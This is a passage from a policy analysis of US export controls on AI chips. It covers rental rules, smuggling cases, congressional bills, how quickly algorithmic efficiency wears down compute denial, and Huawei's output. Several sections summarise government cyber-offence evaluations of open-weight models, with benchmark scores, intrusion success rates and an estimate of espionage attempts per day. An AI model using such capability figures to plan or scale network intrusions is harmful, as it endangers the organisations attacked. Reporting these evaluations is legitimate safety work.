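The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, or only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. They could train a model like South Korea's A.X K1 in about eleven weeks, or run about twenty copies of Kimi K3. That is too little computing power for frontier training or large public services, but enough for a good deal of ordinary business and research, and presumably for some espionage, which may need only a few copies of a model.

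An operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing its chips between buildings. BIS adds together "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster explains as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This test fits training better than everyday use, because chips training one model have to exchange data constantly. It is less clear when sites that answer customers' questions would count as linked, since their chips can work separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together, which they can do until 19 January 2027.

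The rule also applies after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian operator imports 2,000 H100s for local banks, loses the contract, and offers the chips to a Chinese AI company. The operator needs an American licence even though the chips have not moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. This applies whether or not the operator took part in the original sale.

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious only for companies that plan to buy more chips. The deadline may also affect deals made in a hurry. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported, a few days before BIS released the rule, that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they expected Washington to tighten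 the rules. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes several "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal, so operators may also face disputes over past rentals.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because it says they do not pose the same threat. This spares a large and mostly harmless business. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so the exemption will be hard to police unless operators look more closely at what their customers do.

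To prevent diversion, another part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that sales to American companies are exempt only if monthly reports follow. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The diffusion rule would have favoured American cloud companies in much the same way. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties ranging from import restrictions to a lower standing in the export-control system.

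When BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule, it also removed the classification it had created for controlled model weights. It kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule, without which the new licence requirements would have covered far fewer chips. BIS made it harder for chip designers from restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, which McGuire presents as a way to stop Chinese shell companies from using TSMC and Samsung.

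### Chips on American soil, and the choice of five countries

A Chinese company can still rent chips inside the United States, because the rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, not to deliveries within the country. Rogelberg reports estimates by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that American data centres supply about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. Most of that goes to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The group's central estimate is that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips from American cloud companies, well over a hundred times the number that would require a licence in Malaysia. The estimates range from 10,000 to 200,000.

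This gap is more strange than dangerous. Some of ByteDance's rented chips may serve TikTok's American business, of which it still owns 19.9 per cent. American authorities can also watch or shut down a data centre in Virginia far more easily than one in Malaysia, and the Carnegie Endowment suggested in May 2026 that Chinese companies prefer third countries for this reason. McGuire is more worried about a related gap in sales controls. American law does not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, and McGuire thinks one such firm, Aivres, may have passed chips to Megaspeed. Aivres is an affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

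BIS gives the same reason for adding all five countries to the licence requirement, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but the public evidence varies greatly by country. The customs gap concerns Malaysia, the OBON servers went to Thailand, and Megaspeed is based in Singapore. Prosecutors in Singapore also accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation, which the executive denies. None of these cases involves Brazil or Indonesia. Rogelberg lists Indonesia among the common stops for chips on their way to China, so Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain. Officials may have classified evidence or may expect smugglers to move there next, but a Brazilian cloud company applying for a licence can't tell which.

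Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's report, expects smuggling networks to turn to Japan, Taiwan and Europe as Southeast Asia becomes more difficult. Most buyers in those places need no licence because their governments are American partners. To require licences for Japan, Washington would have to treat a close ally as it now treats Malaysia.

### Who checks

Much of the rule depends on what the supplier knows. American export law defines knowledge broadly, so a supplier can count as knowing if it is aware that misuse is highly probable or deliberately ignores the signs. BIS also requires chip exporters, foreign factories and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership by someone in an embargoed state. But even years of inquiry into a single buyer can leave much in doubt, as the Megaspeed case shows. Jensen Huang told senators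 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia could not be held responsible for the companies to which its customers sold. Suppliers will be able to make the same defence under the new rule.

Suppliers also have a commercial reason not to examine orders too closely. Prosecutors allege that Liaw pressed Super Micro's compliance staff, who had raised concerns about suspicious orders, to "speed up their compliance review". McGuire sees a "massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia, whatever its executives knew, and takes it as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

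The alternative is for BIS to do more of the checking itself, but it is a small agency with worldwide responsibilities. It has to judge rental licences case by case, read monthly reports from exporters, handle applications for five more countries, and find operators that never applied. When the government wanted to know where Megaspeed's chips were, it asked Nvidia to count them. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, and the first indictment to make definite claims about Megaspeed came in December 2026. Chips become outdated so quickly that a shipment can lose much of its value before investigators prove where it went. Late punishment may still deter future smuggling, but it does not take back the computing power that smugglers have already obtained.

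More inspectors would not help if the government chose not to act on what they found. ABC News reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Commerce Department of being slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which now has to enforce the November rule, made the unusual announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The bureau's own leaders may have been reluctant to go so far.

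### Three bills in Congress

Congress is trying to make some of the controls harder for an administration to relax. Three export-control bills are in the final House version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips. BIS already refuses to license Blackwell sales to China, so the act's immediate effect would be to stop the president from changing that policy in a trade deal. BIS does license sales of the H200, which is from an older and weaker generation.

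The Chip Security Act most directly addresses diversion. It would require companies to track the location of advanced AI processors, which could have shown within days whether 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysia. But tracking would not prevent remote access, because rented chips stay at their declared location.

Reuters describes the Match Act as a way to press American allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment for China. McGuire says it would ban all exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, an older type than the extreme ultraviolet machines the Netherlands already withholds. The act would have little effect on chip smuggling or rented computing in middle states, but it would make it harder for China to replace the chips it could no longer obtain there.

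A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit powers over renting. Representative Michael Lawler introduced it in 2025 and the House has passed it, but it is not among the three in the defence bill. For now, the limits on renting depend on BIS's interim rule, which the present administration or a later one could withdraw as easily as the diffusion rule was withdrawn.

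As of 9 December 2026, none of the three bills was law. They were part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved their inclusion. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defense bill.

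## How long a denial of compute lasts

Even if Congress passed all of these bills and nobody smuggled another chip, a state without frontier compute would come closer to any given level of AI capability each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach that level with less compute. Denying the state chips delays it, and the length of the delay depends on how far short of the compute required it starts and how fast that requirement falls.

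### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two reasons why training costs fall. The first is better chips. The number of operations AI chips perform per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The second is better algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same result. Between 2012 and 2022, they halved the compute needed for 93 per cent accuracy on a standard image-recognition test every nine months. The cost of training a model to that accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Language models have also become cheaper to train. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price.

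Export controls can block only part of the gain in AI capability that comes with time. The diffusion rule set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), so a buyer could not have gained computing power under them by waiting for better chips. The buyer would still have gained from better algorithms, which spread through papers, open models and people who change jobs.

Suppose that a capability takes C operations to train today, that a state can perform c operations, and that better algorithms divide the requirement by g every year. After t years the requirement is C/g^t. The state can train the model itself once this has fallen to c, which happens when

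t = ln(C/c) / ln(g)

Take a company with 1,700 H100s, about the number that the diffusion rule would have let a buyer in a middle state import each year without a licence. If it runs them for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they perform

1,700 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations

That is some 19 times short of 10^26, the level at which the rule would have controlled a model's weights. Barnett cites estimates of g that range from 3 to 60, which give

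g = 3: t = ln(19) / ln(3) ≈ 2.7 years

g = 60: t = ln(19) / ln(60) ≈ 0.7 years

With today's algorithms, the same chips would take almost five years to perform 10^26 operations. At either rate of progress, the company would finish sooner if it waited for better methods and then trained for 90 days.

Long delays are hard to achieve because the wait grows only logarithmically as the exporter cuts the buyer's compute. For each extra year, the exporter has to divide that compute by g again. Cutting the company from 1,700 chips to 170 would add 2.1 years to its wait if g is 3, but less than seven months if g is 60. If leaks let the company double its stock of chips every year, the divisor would become ln(2g), and the wait at g = 3 would fall from 2.7 years to 1.6.

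The formula covers only the final training run. A developer also needs engineers, data and a lot of compute for experiments, so 2.7 years is too short an estimate for a beginner even if g is 3.

### Why estimates of g differ so much

Barnett's low figure comes from work by Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates near this figure, including a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4 times a year. These estimates imply that the compute requirement halves every six to eight months.

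The high figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason step by step. For each score level on a set of ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the lines gives a factor of about 60 a year, while the median is 16. The individual lines range from 2 to almost 30,000 because each is based on a handful of models. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

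A critic objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used far more compute than they needed. Scher left them out and still got 44 by one method and 16 by the other. The critic accepted this but still doubted that the method was reliable. The critic then made a forecast for models as good as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out in September 2025. The forecast implied that the compute needed to train such a model would fall about 13-fold in a year, and Scher also thought this quite likely. DeepSeek had used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train its model, less than the company with 1,700 H100s could perform in 90 days.

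The two ends of the range also measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly later developers can match what others have already done. Later developers know the result is possible and can train on the leading model's answers. Progress at the frontier, where nobody has a better model to copy, may be slower. Catch-up is the right measure for a state that the United States refuses to supply. But later developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, which would make catch-up look faster than it is.

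Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports published estimates that training efficiency improves by a factor of between 1.1 and 300 a year, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Its best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Better algorithms alone can't easily explain even a factor of 10, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, a model of broadly similar design from six years earlier. Better training data, including text produced by stronger models, probably accounts for much of the gain. DistilBERT, an early model trained on the outputs of the larger BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. How fast a state catches up may therefore depend on whether it can query good foreign models, and chip controls don't affect that access.

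Gains may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the gains between 2017 and 2023, measured in logarithms, to two changes that help more in larger runs. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the basis of today's language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In an example that Epoch AI takes from the paper, a modern Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a state confined to small runs gains less each year than the formula assumes, and denial lasts longer. But the paper extrapolates to 10^23 operations from experiments that stopped at 10^18.

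*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation, that developers found methods suited to large runs because their runs kept getting larger. Under a lasting shortage of compute, they might instead find methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, denying chips to a capable country would push its researchers to develop methods that need less compute, and the denial would lose its effect sooner.

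| Estimate | g, per year | Wait for the company with 1,700 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^23 operations | 2.2 | 3.7 years |
| Barnett's low figure | 3 | 2.7 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1.3 years |
| Scher's median | 16 | 1.1 years |
| Barnett's high figure | 60 | 0.7 years |

Although the estimates of g differ by a factor of almost 30, the waits differ only by a factor of five. A planner could reasonably assume a wait of one to three years for a buyer of this size that had to train the model itself.

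### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues call the falling compute requirement the access effect, because it lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The same improvements also let every developer train a better model with the same budget, which they call the performance effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute.

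To show how the effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company, then the individual. By then the large investor has a much better model. The gap widens further if the large investor also spends more. The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010. If g were 3, the company with 1,700 H100s would match today's 10^26 model after 2.7 years. By then, if the doubling continued, the largest runs would use about 40 times as much compute as today's. If g were 60, the company would catch up to today's model in 0.7 years, when the largest runs would use less than three times as much compute as today's.

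Leading developers also disclose less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Improvements that stay inside one company let that company build more capable models, but they don't reduce the compute others need to reach a given capability until the improvements leak or somebody rediscovers them.

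Defenders of compute controls rely on the performance effect when critics say that better algorithms will make the controls useless. Aarne and Petrie (2025) make this argument in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of chips that could prove how their owners use them. They argue that those with the most compute will very probably stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences against weaker ones, so governments need to control only the moving frontier and can let older capabilities spread.

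This is a good reply if the aim is to preserve a lead. If the aim is to prevent harm, it depends on whether a better model can defend against a worse one. Pilz and colleagues think it may in cybersecurity, where the leader can find flaws before attackers do, but they are much less confident about biology. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. Such models can also take little compute to train. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about 10^20 operations. The company with 1,700 H100s could perform that many in two and a half minutes, so no limit on frontier compute would keep anyone from training a model of that size.

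A lead also gives little advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader has almost nothing left to gain and everyone else can catch up. Face recognition is already very accurate too, so denying frontier compute is a poor way to stop a government from watching its citizens.

Even where defence works, defenders need access to the better model. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the United States can now revoke it, as it did in June 2026. A better model in California does little to protect a hospital in Brazil unless someone in California repairs the software the hospital runs or lets Brazilians use the model to repair it.

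### Computer thresholds in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to restrict exports of computers above a fixed speed, even as computers improved. In the 1990s it measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A system that took effect in January 1996 sorted countries into four tiers. In the tier that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, a civilian buyer could import a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The Clinton administration raised that limit four times, to 85,000 by January 2001, and the Bush administration raised it to 190,000 a year later. The limit rose 27-fold in six years, equivalent to doubling every 15 months.

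Officials raised the threshold because ordinary products kept exceeding it and because buyers could link several permitted machines to do the work of a forbidden one, not because a 7,000-MTOPS machine had become less useful for designing weapons. In 1999 Apple advertised that its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the export controls. The government kept control over the fastest computers of the day, which is roughly what Aarne and Petrie recommend for AI, but gave up on denying any particular level of performance.

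Controls on AI chips have begun to loosen in a similar way. BIS set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800 in October 2023, and in January 2026 it allowed case-by-case licensing for China up to 21,000. Unlike the buyers of the late 1990s, Chinese companies still need a licence for these chips. Aarne and Petrie note that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips, but they would probably exempt the cards from controls because a state or large company could hardly gather enough of them in secret. A frontier training run now needs many thousands of chips working together, so a gaming card above the threshold matters less than a fast desktop computer did in 1999.

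### Kimi K3 and its successor

A state doesn't have to wait until it can train a model itself if somebody else publishes one. The best-documented example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. It can process images and take in a million tokens of text at once. Moonshot AI is based in an embargoed state, but it may have had some banned Nvidia servers, which it disputes.

A week after the release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used two tests. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, a model must turn a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network that AISI also used to test Claude Mythos Preview, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through it.

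| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the 76.2 per cent average is for top American models that the agencies did not name. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap with the American models. That is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers learns best what those answers cover, and American companies try to stop their models from answering requests to write cyberattacks.

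The assessment was preliminary. UK AISI / CAISI could run only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench and is imprecise. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot AI then released the weights under a custom licence (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), so anyone with enough chips could run the model.

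The gap in that assessment did not last long. On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's next model matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new and better-protected networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successes cost about $42. The results show that the models are close, but there were too few attempts to tell which is better.

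Neither model broke into Zero Energy, the hardened network that OpenAI's newest models had breached the week before. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held at 4 to 7 months, while the models that anyone can download have become more capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

Chinese developers have kept this close with far less hardware. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. The formula converts a sevenfold shortage into a lag of about 21 months if g is 3, ten months if it is 10, and just under six months if it is 60. A lag of 4 to 7 months therefore suggests either that catch-up is near the fast end of the estimates or that Chinese developers have more help than the count includes, from chips rented abroad or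 from distillation. The comparison is crude, because national totals are a poor guide to the size of one training run and AISI's gap covers only hacking.

In a middle state, the company with 1,700 H100s would need g to be above 150 to train a frontier model sooner than it could download an equivalent. Refusing it more chips therefore has almost no effect on when it gets a model of that quality. The date depends on whether Moonshot AI and its rivals keep up with the frontier and keep publishing their weights, and they could stop doing either.

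### Encryption, and what chips still limit

Published weights raise a problem the United States faced with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until 1996 the government classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies could generally export mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits, short enough for an attacker to try every key. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and scanned it back into computers in Europe.

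In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000, the Clinton administration dropped most of the export controls on encryption. The controls had also done lasting damage to security in the United States, because software companies had built the weak, short-key encryption allowed for export into their products. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use it.

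Once people abroad had copies of PGP, the United States could not use the law to take them back, and the same is true of Kimi K3. But PGP ran on any personal computer, so anyone with a copy could use all of its features. Kimi K3 needs 35 H100s just to load, so the company with 1,700 of them could run 48 copies, while an American developer with the equivalent of 600,000 could run about 17,000.

Denial can therefore still limit how much a state does with a model it has downloaded. It also affects the quality of the answers, because current reasoning models do better when they run longer, as Barnett points out. A state with few chips has to choose between many quick answers and a few good ones. Pilz and colleagues add that if two rivals reach the same ceiling in quality, the one with more chips can still defend itself better by running more copies, or faster ones.

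The limit constrains espionage much less. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy. If an open model of that ability needed the same time and as many chips as Kimi K3, 48 copies could make about 75 attempts a day. Most attempts would fail on real networks, which have defenders, but few intelligence agencies could follow up 75 intrusions a day.

Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model of similar ability released five months later. On tasks that both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and the DeepSeek model $0.28. These are advertised prices, which depend on profit margins as well as on chips, but a 45-fold difference probably reflects some saving in compute. A state with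 a fixed stock of chips can then do more with it every year, even if American developers can still run hundreds of times as many copies.

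## Whether denial builds up rival chipmakers

The United States can ration chips only as long as the states it refuses can't buy comparable ones elsewhere. Critics of the controls argue that refusing buyers helps rival chipmakers catch up. On their account, American companies lose sales and have less to spend on research, while the buyers they turn away give their money to a rival. The rival improves its chips, and its new customers write software for them. Eventually any state that Washington refuses can buy from the rival, so the United States loses its leverage.

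Brookings based its criticism of the diffusion rule partly on this argument. It described American leadership in computing as a feedback cycle in which foreign sales pay for the next generation of chips, and named Brazil, India, Israel and the Emirates as countries able to invest in other sources. Jensen Huang makes the same argument about China, where the rival is Huawei. The first step of the argument, the loss of research money, is the weakest, but the argument can hold without it.

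### Nvidia's revenue without China

McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls. In the year to January 2025, customers headquartered in China still accounted for $25 billion of its $130.5 billion revenue, or 19 per cent. The following year, revenue from these customers fell to $19.7 billion while total revenue grew to $215.9 billion, reducing their share to 9 per cent.

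Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter ending January 2027, assuming no sales of data-centre computing hardware to China, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). That is roughly its revenue for the whole year to January 2025, when it still had large Chinese sales.

Research has not suffered either. Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on it in the year to January 2026, 43 per cent more than the year before. The company is not short of research money, since it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks in the quarter to October 2026 alone.

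Huang put the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2025, if Nvidia could offer competitive products there. Spread evenly over the year, that would add $12.5 billion to a quarter in which Nvidia took in $115.8 billion. It would add less if the chips had to come out of other customers' orders, which is likely while chips are scarce. Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February* reports that Nvidia's finance chief expected supplies of its advanced chips to stay tight. As long as they do, selling to China mostly changes who gets the chips. If the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips left over, losing China would cost it much more.

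### What Huawei gains from a protected market

There is better evidence that Nvidia's absence has helped Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports a claim by Eric Xu, who heads the company, that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Huang says that Nvidia's share there has "dropped to zero" and that American policy has "already largely backfired". Both men are describing open sales, which exclude the large share of China's AI compute that comes from smuggled and rented chips. Huawei's AI chip business is also still small compared with Nvidia's data-centre business, which takes in $12 billion about every ten days.

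Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chips long before 2022. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chipmaking in 2014, and Epoch AI dates the first release of CANN, the software that runs Ascend chips, to 2018. But the government's aims don't explain what Chinese companies did. In 2021, a Chinese cloud company could buy Nvidia's best chips, with software its engineers already knew, and had little reason to buy anything else. The controls gave such companies a commercial reason to buy Chinese chips, as Beijing had been urging.

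The critics' best case is about software. Engineers write AI programs for Nvidia chips with a set of tools called CUDA. Leading AI companies push those chips to their limits and find faults, and Nvidia uses what they find to fix the tools and design its next chip. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could build up a similar exchange with Chinese developers, because the controls push them onto Huawei's Ascend chips and a shortage of compute makes them work hard to get the most out of those chips. Huawei has published much of the code for CANN, its counterpart to CUDA. It has also built the Ascend 950, its 2026 chip, to run instructions in much the same style as CUDA.

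So far the results are modest. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA. But improving CANN doesn't require advanced factories, so American controls on chipmaking equipment can do little to slow Huawei's progress in software.

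### Why Huawei can't make more

The controls on equipment and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are. Epoch AI compares the two companies' 2026 output, using assumed prices for each company's flagship chip.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their combined computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Flagship chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
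| Peak speed on 4-bit numbers, trillion operations a second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its chips together provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Its real performance is probably lower because of the software.

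One cause is lithography, because SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for a similar process at TSMC.

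Memory is currently the tighter limit. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, before the American export control on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Half of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in during 2025, and 80,000 use memory smuggled in more recently. That leaves about 240,000 with high-bandwidth memory made in China.

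Even this last figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was yet producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume in November. In early December, Huawei asked prospective buyers of its upcoming Ascend 960DT chip to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026).

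Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as its domestic supply in 2028 would raise that to about 11 per cent. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

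Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei alone made 800,000. Much of the difference came from processors that TSMC had unknowingly made for Huawei and from stockpiled memory, neither of which Huawei can easily obtain again. But even if Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei were four times too low, Nvidia would still make more than six times as much computing power as Huawei.

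When the United States refuses to sell chips, it sends customers to Huawei, but Huawei can't serve them all because the United States and its allies also refuse to sell lithography machines and memory. If the Netherlands or South Korea relaxed its part of those controls, the chip controls would help Huawei much more.

### How many chips Huawei could export

Huawei does not say how many chips it could spare for foreign buyers. McGuire argued in December 2025 that China makes too few to build large data centres both at home and abroad, and found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China. The 35,000 GB300 chips that the United States then planned to sell to the Emirates had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei would produce in China in 2025.

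Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by nine months but admitted that it still could not make enough chips to meet demand. Each chip it exports therefore leaves one fewer for Chinese developers.

Beijing might accept that cost for political reasons, and a small share of Huawei's output would go a long way in a middle state. Suppose Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 production. That would be 150,000 chips with the computing power of

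880,000 × 0.1 = 88,000 H100s

That is about 1.8 times what the diffusion rule would have let a middle state import over three years under ordinary licences. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, reports that Malaysia is considering Ascend chips for a government cloud with a budget of $494 million. At $20,000 a chip, that entire budget would buy under 2 per cent of Huawei's yearly output.

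Most middle states want chips mainly to run models. Huawei's chips are less far behind for this use because, at the assumed prices, the Ascend 950DT offers the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei can't supply a cluster for frontier training in the Gulf without leaving its customers at home short of chips. It could equip a dozen ministries, which is a much smaller threat to American security but could still win it customers and friends.

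### The H20 and the H200

Since July 2025 the Trump administration has tried the opposite policy by licensing some chip sales to China. The first chip it licensed was the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is much better for running models than for training them. Nvidia (2025) reports that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025 before the government began to require a licence. It could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

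The US government began granting H20 licences in July. In August it announced it would take 15 per cent of the proceeds, but Fortune (2025) reports that by the end of that month it had published no regulation for this. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden means of tracking it or switching it off, which Nvidia denied. They also asked whether a company that obeyed American export controls was illegally discriminating against Chinese customers. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the August licences.

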